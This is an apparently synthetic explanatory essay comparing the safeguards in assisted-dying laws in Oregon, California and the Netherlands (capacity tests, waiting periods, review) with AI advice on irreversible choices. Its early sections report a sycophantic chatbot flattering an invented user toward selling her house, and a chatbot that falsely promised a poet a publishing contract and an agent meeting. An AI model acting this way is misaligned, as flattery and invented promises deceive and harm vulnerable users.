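# Safeguards when AI systems influence irreversible life decisions

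## Irreversible decisions and the four safeguards

An irreversible decision is a choice whose main effects a person cannot later undo without unbearable harm or loss. Ending one's life is the extreme case, but refusing an operation, having a child or selling a home can be nearly as hard to undo. A growing number of countries have written safeguards into law for the decision to die with medical help: an assessment of the person's mental capacity, a waiting period, an independent review, and rules against undue influence. People now also bring irreversible decisions to AI advisers, meaning general chatbots, companion apps and agents that they consult about their own lives, whether or not the systems were built for that purpose. How far the legal safeguards could apply to such advice is an open question.

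Marta is an invented user of one such chatbot. She is 57, divorced, and owns her house outright. For seven months she has been asking the chatbot whether to sell the house and move abroad to join a man she met online and has never seen in person. Most of the conversations are about small things, such as how to answer one of his messages, how much the house might sell for, which visa she would need, and why her sister is so hostile. The chatbot gives long, encouraging replies at two in the morning, when her sister is asleep.

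### Degrees of irreversibility

Some of the decisions in Marta's plan are much harder to undo than others. If she cancels a flight, she loses the fare. Quitting her job is harder to undo, since at 57 she may not find another. After selling the house, she could in principle buy another, though probably a smaller one. She could not do so if she had sent the money to a man who then disappeared.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that irreversibility may be a continuum of this kind. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, since even an afternoon spent on tennis can't be recovered, so it is more useful to ask how much it would cost to reverse an effect. He adds a second sense, in which a loss is irreversible because nothing else is of the same kind. Marta might one day buy an equally good house, but it would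 not be the one her children grew up in.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions that together make delay worthwhile: the outcome is uncertain, the step cannot be undone, and there is a chance to learn more before taking it. Permanence alone is no reason for caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein remarks, but nobody takes special precautions against it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument for delay in 1974 about a redwood forest that loggers might clear, but it applies equally well to a house. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that the move is worth 100 to Marta if the man is what he appears to be and −100 if he is not, and that there is a 60% chance he is genuine. A visit of a few months would settle the matter but lower her result by 10, whatever she then decides.

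Sell now: (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 100) = 20

Visit first, and sell only if he is genuine: (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 0) − 10 = 50

Selling now looks worthwhile by itself, but the visit is worth 30 more because it lets her drop the plan in the bad case. If the sale were reversible, so that she could cancel it for 5, selling now would be worth 58, more than the visit. If the visit taught her nothing, she would pay 10 for the same gamble. Likewise, a legal waiting period helps only if a person can learn something or change her mind while it runs. Sunstein also points out that both acting and waiting may cause irreversible losses. A genuine man may tire of waiting, and a dying patient may lose the ability to choose before the wait is over.

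### Decisions that change the person who decides

The sum above depends on Marta knowing how much each outcome is worth to her. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone can know this for the largest decisions, in *Opting* (1984/85), an essay she later reworked as *Big Decisions* (2006). She used the word "opting" for a decision with four features. First, it is likely to change the person's core beliefs and desires, making her in some sense a different person. Second, it cannot be undone, or undoing it would demand too much. Third, the person knows both of these things when she decides, and believes that she has a real choice. Fourth, she goes on judging her life against the option she turned down.

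On the usual account, people choose rationally when they pick whatever best satisfies their desires given their beliefs. Opting replaces the beliefs and desires on which the choice was based, and nobody can tell in advance what the new ones will be like. A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because parenthood had made all his friends boring. He had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. Whether he chose well depends on whether the choice is judged by his old beliefs and desires or his new ones. The philosopher L. A. Paul later drew attention to such cases as "transformative choices". On her view, as summarised by Oxford University Press (2021), there may be no satisfactory reasons for making them, at least on the assumptions of standard decision theory.

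Ullmann-Margalit did not conclude that people who opt are irrational. She thought it reasonable, where circumstances allow, to replace the one big decision with small, reversible steps. In her example, which is close to Marta's case, a scholar offered a post in a country she has never seen might first teach there for a term, then spend a year there with her family, and only then decide. A few months abroad would likewise teach Marta about the man and about who she becomes when she lives there, but no such trial is possible when the decision leads to death.

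Taking small steps can also go wrong. In what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting, a person makes a series of minor decisions and sees only in retrospect that together they set the course of her life. In converting, a person knows that her life is about to change but feels she has no choice. Marta may well be drifting. She has never decided whether to emigrate, only to answer a message, to ask an estate agent for a valuation, and to tell the man "yes, probably in the spring".

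*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Eugene Yu Ji, 2026) applies this vocabulary to AI. On this account, a user can have plenty of options on the screen and feel she is choosing among them, yet lose the ability to question the goal itself. A ranking or a confident recommendation makes one future look settled. Encouragement then moves her further towards it, particularly if the model is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or her interests. She drifts or converts, although she appears to an onlooker to be opting.

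Ji begins with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over months, a chatbot praised the poems, offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where in his town to meet an agent to sign it. When no agent came, he printed more than 500 pages of the chat and took them by train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

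The paper sets out three requirements for AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. "Existential honesty" means stating what a prediction cannot settle, such as what it will be like to live the life in question. "Ecological rationality" means fitting advice to the person's circumstances, since someone with few trusted advisers and no savings cannot treat a chatbot's answer as one opinion among many. "Counterfactual reparation" means keeping alternatives in view before a person commits, recording the assumptions behind a recommendation, and helping people return to paths they gave up because of bad advice.

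The argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of how often AI advice produces drift, or whether a chatbot does so more than a persuasive friend would. It also departs slightly from its source. Ullmann-Margalit's convert feels compelled from within, while Ji writes of coercion, which is closer to undue influence. Reparation also helps least when the stakes are highest. A company might conceivably help Marta back into the housing market, but nobody can do the equivalent for someone who has died, so the safeguards for that decision have to operate mostly beforehand.

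### What each safeguard is for

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Assessing it helps identify people who ask for something irreversible when dementia, delirium or severe mental illness has left them unable to decide about it. A widely used definition by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum has four parts, which *Assessment of decisional capacity* (Kupsch, Gather and colleagues, 2025) lists as understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the ability to evidence a choice. The case of a patient who will probably die unless surgeons amputate her gangrenous foot shows how these parts differ.

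A patient fails on understanding if, after several plain explanations, she still cannot say what the operation is for or what may happen without it. She fails on appreciation if she understands that gangrene kills but does not appreciate that this applies to her, and insists that her own blackened foot is merely dirty. She fails on reasoning if she cannot get from her own aims to a decision, for example if she wants above all to live until her daughter's wedding but gives the wedding as her reason for refusing the one operation likely to get her there. She fails to evidence a choice if she agrees every morning and refuses every afternoon for a week, or if she cannot communicate an answer by any means. Refusal is not itself a failure, and a patient who would rather die than lose the foot, and can explain why, may pass on all four counts. Some critics find the definition too cognitive and want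 assessors to consider values and emotions as well.

Marta would pass a capacity assessment, because she can describe how romance fraud works, accepts that it could happen to her, weighs that risk against another ten years alone, and says clearly what she wants. But suppose the man writes every evening that he will be ruined unless the sale goes through by June, and has talked her into breaking off contact with her sister. Then, even if she reasons faultlessly from what she knows, her decision may be the result of undue influence, which is pressure or abuse of trust that makes a decision no longer the person's own, even if she has capacity. English courts can set aside a gift on this ground even when the giver was of sound mind.

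A capacity test can miss such pressure. The MacCAT-T, a structured interview, covers the four abilities but not pressure, while two other instruments that Kupsch and colleagues examined include questions about it. But the patients who depend most on the person pressuring them may be the least able to notice the pressure or report it. Some laws therefore require an independent witness to the written request, or impose an initiation ban, which forbids professionals to raise assisted dying before the patient does.

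A waiting period is the legally required minimum time between a request and the act. It protects people from acting on a passing wish, such as one expressed in the first week after a diagnosis. It protects them much less from steady pressure, which can outlast any fixed number of days. The man who writes to Marta every evening, for example, can keep writing for as long as the waiting period lasts.

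Independent review is a check by someone with no stake in the outcome, meant to catch mistakes, haste or bias in the first assessment. *Assisted dying in practice* (Scobie, Hutchings and colleagues, 2025), a study of 15 jurisdictions for the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, found that assessment by a second clinician is common. In Spain and New Zealand, an oversight body must also approve the case before the act (prior review), so it can stop a mistake. In the Netherlands and Belgium, a committee examines the file only after the death (retrospective review), so it can only find a mistake and perhaps deter the next one.

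Prior review also takes time that some applicants do not have. In Spain, approval for assisted dying usually takes 30 to 40 days, and 152 people, almost 30% of applicants in 2022, died before receiving it. Scobie and colleagues note that long timescales can also reflect the rigour of the process. The figure does not show how many of the 152 would have gone ahead with an assisted death.

### Assisted-dying laws as a comparison

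Assisted dying here means lawful medical help to end one's life, whether the person takes the drug or a clinician gives it. Opponents often call it assisted suicide or euthanasia. Switzerland has allowed assistance given without selfish motives since 1942. Oregon's law took effect in 1997, and the Dutch and Belgian laws date from 2002. *Assisted dying laws multiply* (Nugent, 2026), a commentator's tally from September 2026, counts 28 places where parliaments or courts have legalised assisted dying in the past ten years, compared with ten in the twenty years before. The 28 include Canada, Spain, Austria, New Zealand, Colombia, Ecuador, Uruguay and seven jurisdictions within Australia.

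The tally includes France, where the National Assembly gave final approval to an assisted dying bill on July 15, 2026. According to Reuters' *The legal status of assisted dying in different countries* (2026), the prime minister said he would refer it to the Constitutional Council. Reuters lists 11 jurisdictions in the United States (ten states and the District of Columbia), while Nugent's figures imply 14, probably because Reuters leaves out the newest laws.

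Attempts elsewhere have failed or stalled. A bill for England and Wales passed the House of Commons in 2025 but fell in the House of Lords in March 2026. On September 11 the Commons voted 286 to 270 against changing the law, according to *UK, Canada and Sweden are Pushing to Expand Assisted Suicide* (Rojas, 2026), published by a campaigning site that opposes the practice. Slovenia's parliament passed a law in July 2025, but voters rejected it in a referendum that November, according to *Asistovanou sebevraždu povoluje jen několik zemí, podobně jako eutanazii* (Týden, 2026), a Czech news summary. Portugal's 2023 law has never taken effect because the Constitutional Court struck down parts of it.

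These laws are useful for thinking about AI advice because legislators have tried the same few safeguards, in many combinations, on an irreversible decision. The results are also on record, since almost all the jurisdictions that Scobie and colleagues studied publish formal reports, usually every year. But the people in those reports tend to be older and terminally ill, commonly with cancer, and they are already dealing with doctors. Most people who ask a chatbot about a marriage or a house are in a very different position.

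The main difference is that an assisted-dying law controls access to the act, while an AI adviser usually controls only what it says. Under such a law, certain doctors, and in some places a committee, must approve the act before it can lawfully happen. If the second doctor refuses or the waiting period has not ended, the patient does not get the drug. But if Marta's chatbot would not discuss the sale until she had waited two weeks, she could call an estate agent that afternoon or ask another chatbot. Her gatekeepers, if she has any, are the lawyer who handles the sale, the bank that sends the money and the consulate that issues the visa, and none of them has seen the seven months of conversation. An AI agent that could list the house or transfer the proceeds would be an exception, because it could delay the act itself.

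The chatbot is involved much earlier than any gatekeeper. Legal safeguards mostly start when a person makes a request, and by then she has usually talked the matter over and formed the wish. Marta's chatbot was part of those conversations from the beginning, when she was only wondering whether to write back.

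## Oregon's two doctors and waiting period

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which voters approved in 1994 and took effect in 1997, allows a doctor to prescribe a drug that a patient can take to end his life. The safeguards start when the patient asks for the drug, and they rely mainly on two doctors and a short wait. No committee or court has to approve the request. The patient must take the drug himself.

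### The procedure

Walter, an invented 76-year-old patient with pancreatic cancer, first asks his doctor for an assisted death on March 1. To qualify, he must be an adult, be capable of making the decision, and have an illness that will probably kill him within six months. Age or disability alone does not qualify anyone.

The act, set out in the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Revised Statute*, gives most of the duties to the attending physician, the doctor with primary responsibility for treating Walter's illness. She must judge whether he is terminally ill, capable (able to make and communicate health care decisions), and asking voluntarily. She must also tell him his diagnosis and prognosis, the risks and probable result of taking the drug, and the alternatives, including hospice care and pain control.

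She then refers Walter to a consulting physician, who examines him and his records. This second doctor must confirm the diagnosis in writing and verify that Walter is capable, informed and acting voluntarily. The second doctor must be qualified to diagnose the disease, but the act does not require him to work independently of the first doctor, who chooses him.

Neither doctor has to be a psychiatrist. Walter sees a psychiatrist or psychologist only if one of the doctors suspects that depression or another mental disorder is impairing his judgment. That doctor must then refer him, and nobody may prescribe the drug until the specialist has ruled out impaired judgment from a mental disorder.

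Walter also has to sign a written request in front of two witnesses, who attest that, as far as they know, he is capable and nobody is coercing him. Only one witness has to be unrelated to him, inherit nothing from him and not work where he is being treated, so the other could be a daughter who will inherit his house.

Walter must repeat his request aloud at least 15 days after the first one, on March 16 at the earliest. The doctor must then offer him the chance to withdraw. At least 48 hours must also pass between his written request and the prescription, but this doesn't lengthen the total wait if he signs by March 14. The act requires him to have capacity when he asks to die, but it lets him withdraw at any time and in any manner, whatever his mental state.

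Since 2020, patients have been exempt from a waiting period if their doctor expects them to die before it ends. If Walter had only a week to live, he could repeat his request at once, and the doctor could prescribe as soon as she had both oral requests and the written one.

Coercing or unduly influencing a patient to request lethal medication is a serious felony. Insurers may not make a policy depend on whether someone makes or withdraws a request. The doctor must advise Walter to tell his family but cannot turn him down for refusing. The act does not specify how the doctors or witnesses should look for pressure, and it has no initiation ban.

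Oregon's law also doesn't require anyone to assess Walter again on the day he takes the drug. *Assisted dying*, an English physician's critique, points out that a patient can keep the drug at home and take it without going back to the doctor. By then he may have been ill for months longer, and his capacity may have changed.

### Prescriptions and deaths in 2025

Doctors wrote prescriptions for 637 people in 2025, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026). That year 400 people died after taking the prescribed drug, 42 of them with prescriptions from earlier years. In *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026), the authority said it expected the death count to rise as more death certificates arrived.

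Doctors exempted 193 people, or 30% of those who received prescriptions, from the 15-day wait. For the people who died in 2025, the median time from first request to death was 24 days, compared with 39 for those who died between 1998 and 2023. The exemption probably explains part of the fall.

Those who died had known the prescribing doctor for a median of four weeks, compared with nine weeks in the earlier period. Four weeks is close to the median time from request to death, so many had probably met the doctor only when they were ready to ask. A doctor who has known Walter for ten years might notice that he no longer sounds like himself, but one who met him in March has to rely on what he says, his records and perhaps his family.

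A few doctors write many of the prescriptions. Of the 155 who wrote any in 2025, 71% wrote one or two, and one wrote 101. A doctor who writes that many gets far more practice at judging requests than most psychiatrists do. But anything she routinely overlooks will also affect many more patients, and the second doctor is the only other person who must examine them.

Of the 400 people who died, 159 (40%) had worried about being a burden on family, friends or caregivers. Patients could report several concerns, and more of them cited loss of autonomy (89%) and loss of dignity (65%). Worry about being a burden is not in itself a sign of undue influence. Walter might hate having his daughter wash him, even if she would gladly do it for years. He might also have come to see himself as a burden because she complained about missing work. The published figures do not distinguish between these cases.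 Nearly all the patients (94%) had told their families about the plan, so the families could have objected to it or encouraged it.

### People who never take the drug

Since 1997, 5,520 people have received prescriptions and 3,691 of them, or 67%, have died after taking the drug. The other third did not necessarily change their minds. Of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025, 358 took the drug and died, while 100 died of other causes without taking it. The outcome for the remaining 179 was unknown when the authority compiled its figures, and some of them were probably still alive. Among the 458 whose outcome was known, 78% had taken the drug.

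The state does not publish reasons for the 100 people who died without taking the medication. Walter might decide to live as long as he could, die in his sleep a week before his chosen date, or become too confused to go through with it. Only the first would be a change of mind. The figure also leaves out people who changed their minds before they received a prescription, the people a waiting period is meant to help.

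The 100 show that getting a prescription is a reversible step, since it doesn't commit anyone to using it. Some people wait a long time before taking the irreversible step. Among those who died in 2025, the longest interval between first request and death was 2,529 days, almost seven years. For such patients, the 15-day minimum was a very small part of the time they had to reconsider.

### Depression and the two referrals

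Of the patients who qualified in 2025, doctors referred only two for a psychiatric or psychological evaluation. Since 1998, doctors have referred 83 of the 3,691 patients who died. Doctors may be selecting patients carefully, so that few people with impaired judgment get as far as a prescription, or they may be missing cases. The referral figure cannot show which, because doctors report to the state when they write a prescription, and the figure would therefore leave out any patient whom a doctor referred to a psychiatrist and then turned down.

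*Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying* (Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha, 2008) studied 58 people in Oregon, most of them with cancer, who had asked a doctor for an assisted death or contacted an organisation that helps people obtain one. A psychologist visited them at home and gave them a depression questionnaire and a standard diagnostic interview. A psychiatrist then listened to recordings of the interviews, which were mixed with 19 recordings of terminally ill patients who had not asked for an assisted death so that the psychiatrist would not know who had.

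Fifteen of the 58 participants met the researchers' criteria for depression. By the end of the study, 42 participants had died. Of those, 18 had received a prescription and nine had taken the drug. Three of the 18 had met those criteria, and all three took the drug within two months of the interview. No mental health professional had evaluated any of them before the study.

Three out of 18 is one in six, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 41%. Only 28% of the organisation's invited clients took part, and they may not have been typical. The researchers also counted symptoms such as weight loss towards depression even when cancer might have caused them, which could have inflated the number of cases.

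Some of the results suggest that doctors selected patients carefully. Among participants who died, those who had received prescriptions reported a weaker desire to die than those who had not (1.5 against 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10). They also tended to be less hopeless, although that difference could have been due to chance. In an earlier survey that Ganzini and colleagues cite, Oregon doctors described 143 patients who had asked for an assisted death. The doctors considered 20% of them depressed and said that none of these had received a prescription, but the survey could not count depression that the doctors had missed.

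Doctors often fail to notice depression. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a review of research for British doctors, reports that general practitioners recognised depression in only 39% of their depressed patients, even after training. Cancer specialists recognised 13% of severe cases. These figures come from ordinary care, and a doctor may look more closely after a patient asks to die. But the review also reports that some people who have decided on suicide are calm and argue their case well. Such a patient could easily pass a capacity test that mainly assesses reasoning.

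In Oregon, depression disqualifies a person from an assisted death only if it impairs their judgment. Seven of the 15 depressed participants said depression had played no part in their wish for an assisted death, while six said it had influenced them somewhat or strongly. One woman with cancer was treated after her interview, and a psychiatrist recorded that her depression had lifted, but she still took the lethal drug. Nobody knows whether the other two would still have wanted an assisted death if their depression had lifted.

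The study is good evidence that Oregon's procedure misses some depressed patients, but it does not reliably show how many. It also does not establish that depression determined the decision of any of the three patients. Ganzini and colleagues recommended systematic screening, with a fuller evaluation for patients who might need one. Ganzini later cited the study in evidence to the High Court of New Zealand (2015) as an example of how other jurisdictions might improve on Oregon's practice.

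### How well anyone can assess capacity

Referring more patients would help only if specialists could tell whether a disorder was impairing a patient's judgment. Ganzini and colleagues' *Attitudes of Oregon psychiatrists toward physician-assisted suicide* (1996) reports a survey of all 418 psychiatrists in the state, of whom 321 replied. Only 6% were very confident that they could recognize such impairment in a single consultation, 43% were somewhat confident, and 51% were not at all confident. The survey took place before the law came into effect, when the psychiatrists had no experience of such cases. Psychiatrists today may be more confident, though not necessarily more accurate.

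For *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide* (2000), Ganzini, Leong and colleagues surveyed forensic psychiatrists across the United States, who have the most experience of assessing capacity. Of the 290 who replied, 24% thought it unethical for psychiatrists to assess a patient's capacity to choose assisted suicide. Among the rest, 78% wanted a very strict standard, even if it excluded some people who had capacity, and 73% wanted at least two independent examiners. A majority (58%) would have treated major depression as automatic proof of incapacity. Some American courts have held instead that a mental disorder does not by itself make a person unable to decide about treatment.

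The psychiatrists' moral views also affected their answers. Those who believed assisted dying was never acceptable wanted a higher threshold and more examiners than those who accepted it in some cases. Walter might therefore pass with one psychiatrist and fail with another. Several examiners and a judge could reduce this bias, but the researchers warned that only fairly vigorous patients might live long enough to complete such a review.

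A standard test might make assessors more consistent. Kupsch and colleagues reviewed instruments published up to March 2024 and found 23 for assessing capacity to consent to treatment. Six covered all four usual abilities (understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice) and could be applied to a patient's particular decision. The reviewers could obtain only five of these six, and concluded that none of the five could be used for assisted dying requests without limits or adjustment.

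The main difficulty is that all five tests assume the patient is ill and has to decide about treatment. One, designed for people considering electroconvulsive therapy, includes a question about whether they think the staff expect them to stay in hospital. The designers of another say it is not meant for complex cases. The U-Doc, a Swiss form, comes closest. It covers values, emotions and outside pressure as well as the four abilities, and includes a reminder for assessors to think about their own biases. Such a test should be easier to adapt in Oregon, where every applicant must be terminally ill, than in countries that do not require an illness.

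It is harder to find out whether a test of capacity gives the right answer. Researchers have often checked these tests against the judgment of experts, but half of Oregon's psychiatrists did not trust their own judgment of capacity after one consultation. Software for assessing capacity would be hard to check for the same reason, since there is no agreed set of correct answers to test it against. There is also no agreement on whether the pass mark should be higher when the decision is to die.

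### California's shorter wait

California's law, in force since 2016, originally also required 15 days between two oral requests. Patients then had to sign a final form within the 48 hours before taking the drug. In 2022 the state cut the wait to 48 hours and dropped the form. According to KFF Health News' *Asking Never Hurts*, supporters of the law and doctors who worked with it had found that some patients died during the 15 days and others became too weak or disoriented to sign.

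Chris Villegas, who had metastatic bladder cancer, was one of those who died waiting. When he and his wife, Amanda, first asked about an assisted death in 2019, hospital staff wrongly told them that it was illegal. This delayed his formal request, and he died before the 15-day wait was over. Canadian clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients’ loss of decision-making capacity* believed that a ten-day wait there had made patients more likely to lose capacity.

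It is hard to say how often this happened in California. In *Gov. Newsom Praised for Signing Bill*, the advocacy group Compassion and Choices cited a study by Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider, in Southern California. A third of the terminally ill adults in the study who asked for an assisted death died before completing the process. The group applied that proportion to the whole state and estimated that nearly 1,400 people had died this way since 2016. The estimate does not show how many of them would have lived to obtain the drug if the 15-day wait alone had been shortened, because the process also included finding doctors and attending appointments, and often took weeks or months. It also assumes that one provider's patients were typical of the state.

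Most patients now use the shorter wait. The California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2025 Data Report* (2026) reports that 1,739 people both started the process and received a prescription in 2025. Of these, 1,434 (82%) made their two requests 48 hours to 14 days apart, so the old rule would have delayed them. The department counts people as having started only once they have made both requests, so the figures leave out anyone who asked once and then died, lost capacity or changed their mind.

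What happened to people after they received prescriptions was similar in the two states.

| Prescriptions written in 2025 | Oregon | California |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 637 | 1,839 |
| Took the drug and died | 358 (56%) | 1,159 (63%) |
| Died without taking it | 100 (16%) | 300 (16%) |
| Outcome unknown | 179 (28%) | 380 (21%) |

Among patients whose outcome is known, 78% in Oregon and 79% in California took the drug. If California's shorter wait had let through many more people with a passing wish to die, a larger share of Californians might not have taken the drug, but the shares were similar. This is a weak test because the two populations differ, Oregon exempts 30% of its patients from its wait, and a person with a passing wish might take the drug before the wish passes.

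Oregon's exemption keeps the 15-day wait for patients who have time to reconsider, but it depends on a doctor's forecast of when the patient will die. It does not help someone who is likely to live for two months but lose capacity within a week. Walter could be in that position if his cancer had spread to his brain. California's rule would help him, but it shortens the required wait for all patients, including those in no such danger.

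In 2025, Oregon's legislature considered SB 1003, which would have shortened the waiting periods and changed the second doctor's duties, according to Pascone (2025), in *SB 1003 B Staff Measure Summary*. The Lund Report, an Oregon health news site, described a version with a seven-day wait. It quoted Barbara Coombs Lee, a prominent supporter of the existing law, who objected to ending the requirement that a second doctor vouch for the patient's state of mind, which she called a "fail-safe". The National Committee for a Human Life Amendment, which opposes assisted dying, described the proposed wait as 48 hours and reported that the bill had not passed when the session ended in June.

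New York chose a different combination of safeguards. Its law, in force since August 5, 2026, includes mental health evaluations and a five-day wait, according to News Radio 1450 WILM's *Aid In Dying Act Goes Into Effect In NY Today* (2026). Brodsky (2026), in *Medical Aid in Dying Act takes effect Wednesday in NYS*, counts New York as the 13th state to legalise assisted dying.

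## Review after the death in the Netherlands and Belgium

In the Netherlands and Belgium, as in Oregon, a doctor can go ahead with an assisted death without approval from a committee or court, but a committee reads the file of every reported case after the patient has died. These laws also cover more people than Oregon's. Dutch law requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, but the patient need not be dying, and there is no minimum wait. In 98% of Dutch cases a doctor gives the drug, so the doctor is there at the end and can stop if the patient has second thoughts.

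### The criteria and the second doctor

Ending a patient's life at the patient's request is still a crime in the Netherlands, but a doctor who reports the death and has met six criteria of "due care" is exempt from punishment. *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Dutch review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie), lists the criteria. The doctor must be convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also have told the patient about their condition and prospects, and have concluded with the patient that there is no reasonable alternative. At least one other, independent doctor must have seen the patient and given a written opinion on these four points. Finally, the doctor who performs the procedure must do so with due medical care.

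The independent doctor, or consultant, nearly always comes from a national programme that trains doctors for this work. She must have no personal, financial or hierarchical tie to the first doctor and must not be treating the patient. The committees also want her to see the patient alone for at least part of the visit, because even eye contact with a relative or a familiar doctor can stop someone from speaking freely. The first doctor must take the consultant's opinion into account but makes the decision herself.

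### How the committees read a case

After the death, the doctor notifies the municipal coroner, who passes the file to one of five regional committees. The file contains reports by the doctor and the consultant, parts of the medical record, and the patient's written request if there is one. A lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor judge each case. Government ministers appoint the members but may not influence their judgments.

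A staff lawyer first sorts the files. In 2025, 95% appeared to raise no questions. Three members read each of these online and, if they agree, send the doctor a short standard judgment. The other files go to a meeting, as do all cases involving psychiatric illness, advanced dementia or a minor. That year, members moved 65 of the online cases to a meeting. They asked for a written explanation in 18 cases and interviewed the doctor in 23. Judgments took 37 days on average.

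The committees apply two different standards. They check directly whether the doctor informed the patient, consulted an independent colleague and carried out the procedure properly. For the request, the suffering and the lack of alternatives, they ask whether the doctor investigated properly and could reasonably have become convinced that the requirements were met. If a doctor concludes after four long conversations that a severely depressed man has capacity, a committee can find that she acted with due care even if its members would have decided otherwise.

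### Seven adverse findings in 2025

The Dutch committees received 10,341 reports in 2025, or 5.97% of all deaths in the country, according to the health minister's letter to parliament, *Aanbieding RTE jaarverslag 2025* (Hermans, 2026). They judged more than 11,200 cases that year because they were clearing a backlog, and found that doctors had failed to meet the criteria in seven, or about one in 1,600. They had found six such cases the year before.

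Five of the seven findings concerned the procedure. In three, the doctor had not followed the guideline after a complication, so the committee could not rule out that the patient had been aware of what was happening. In the other two, the reporting doctor had not given the drugs himself. In one of these cases, a husband and wife wanted to die at the same moment. Their doctor attended to the husband and asked a trainee, who had never met the wife, to attend to her.

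The sixth case involved a woman in her eighties with Alzheimer's disease who still had capacity. Her doctor introduced the consultant and then, out of professional interest, sat beside her throughout the visit. He said nothing, but she looked at him questioningly several times before answering. The committee found that he and the consultant had in effect acted together, so she had not had an independent assessment.

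The seventh patient had post-traumatic stress disorder and autism. The psychiatrist who ended the patient's life was a friend and colleague of the psychiatrist who gave the second opinion. She had never discussed the patient with him because she wanted him to stay independent. The committee accepted that he could form his own view, but found that she had not tested her own view because she had not discussed the case with him. It did not find that the patient lacked capacity.

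An adverse finding carries no penalty by itself. *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* (van Veen, Widdershoven and colleagues, 2022) explains that the committees can pass a case to the public prosecutor if they have serious doubts about its legality. Trials are very rare. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) describes a case that reached a verdict 17 years after the law took effect.

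The findings probably have more influence on other doctors, who can read them on the committees' website. In 2025 the committees noticed that consultants regularly failed to see patients alone, and asked the training programme to raise this in its courses and newsletter. They also set a time limit for dealing with complications. A review committee in Ontario likewise publishes lessons from past deaths.

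### The 2016 dementia case

A nursing home doctor in The Hague was prosecuted for ending the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia in 2016. While she still had capacity, the woman had written that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. By the time she entered the home, she could no longer make that judgment. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, a commentary on the case, reports that she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said she did not. She no longer understood what euthanasia meant or recognised herself in the mirror. According to Dutch News (2020), the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee, and her son-in-law pushed her down when she sat up and seemed to draw back during the procedure.

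Dutch law allows a written request to replace a spoken one, but it did not specify how clear the document must be or whether the doctor must still ask the patient. The review committee and the medical disciplinary court both objected, mainly to the wording of the request. According to Asscher and van de Vathorst, both bodies also raised the lack of communication with the patient and the absence of any spoken confirmation that she wanted to die.

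Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, arguing that she should have done more to find out whether the woman still wanted to die (Dutch News, *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient*, 2020). A district court acquitted her in 2019, holding that no legal precedent required a doctor to seek confirmation of an earlier wish from a patient without capacity, and that such a requirement would be unreasonable.

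The case then went to the Supreme Court to settle the law, even though the prosecution no longer disputed the acquittal. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* explains that the medical profession's leading view had seemed stricter than the law, which left doctors uncertain. In April 2020 the court ruled that a doctor may act on an earlier written request if advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express a wish, provided the doctor meets the other criteria. It upheld the acquittal and struck down the disciplinary sanction. The committees then revised their guidance to give doctors some room to interpret such requests.

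It took four years, but doctors now have a much clearer rule and have used it more often. According to Medical Xpress (2020), there were fewer than 20 cases of assisted dying in advanced dementia between 2002 and the doctor's trial in 2019. In 2025 alone, the committees judged 11 cases in which the patient had lost capacity and a written request replaced a spoken one. The ruling and the growing number of old people with dementia may both have contributed to the rise. Members from all five regions can comment on each of these cases before the judgment, and the committees publish every one.

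The Supreme Court ruled four years after the woman's death. If it had found her request too vague, the doctor would have faced the consequences, but the ruling could not have helped her. A panel that reviews cases beforehand, such as the one proposed for England and Wales, could have asked her family and nurses what she had meant by "the right time".

The uncertainty may also have harmed patients whose doctors were more cautious. A doctor who believed spoken confirmation was necessary would have refused a patient with a clear written request. That patient might have lived for years in the condition she had tried to avoid.

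The commentary on the case agrees that asking the woman to confirm her request would have made no sense, since she could not have understood the question. But it expresses sympathy for people who find it reprehensible to kill someone who is fully conscious and doesn't know what is about to happen. The ruling settles what a doctor may lawfully do, but people who accept it can still disagree about whether an earlier self should be able to decide for a later one.

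### Published psychiatric cases

Psychiatric cases test the committees' deference to doctors, because both capacity and the chance of recovery are often in doubt. *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands* (Kim, De Vries and Peteet, 2016) examined 66 case summaries that the committees published for 2011 to 2014. Doctors reported 110 psychiatric cases in those years. Two psychiatrists read the summaries and recorded details of the patients, the doctors' opinions and the committees' reasoning.

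The doctors involved disagreed in 16 of the 66 cases (24%). In 13 of these they disagreed about whether the patient could still improve, and in eight about whether she was competent to make the request, with some cases involving both. In eight cases a consulting psychiatrist thought the patient did not meet the criteria while a consultant from general practice thought she did. Most of the disagreements were unresolved when the patient died.

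In their published assessments, the committees discussed the disagreement in only two of the 16 cases. In 43 of the 66 summaries, the assessment contained only wording that could have applied to any case. Seven cases involved no independent psychiatrist, and the committees addressed this in three of them.

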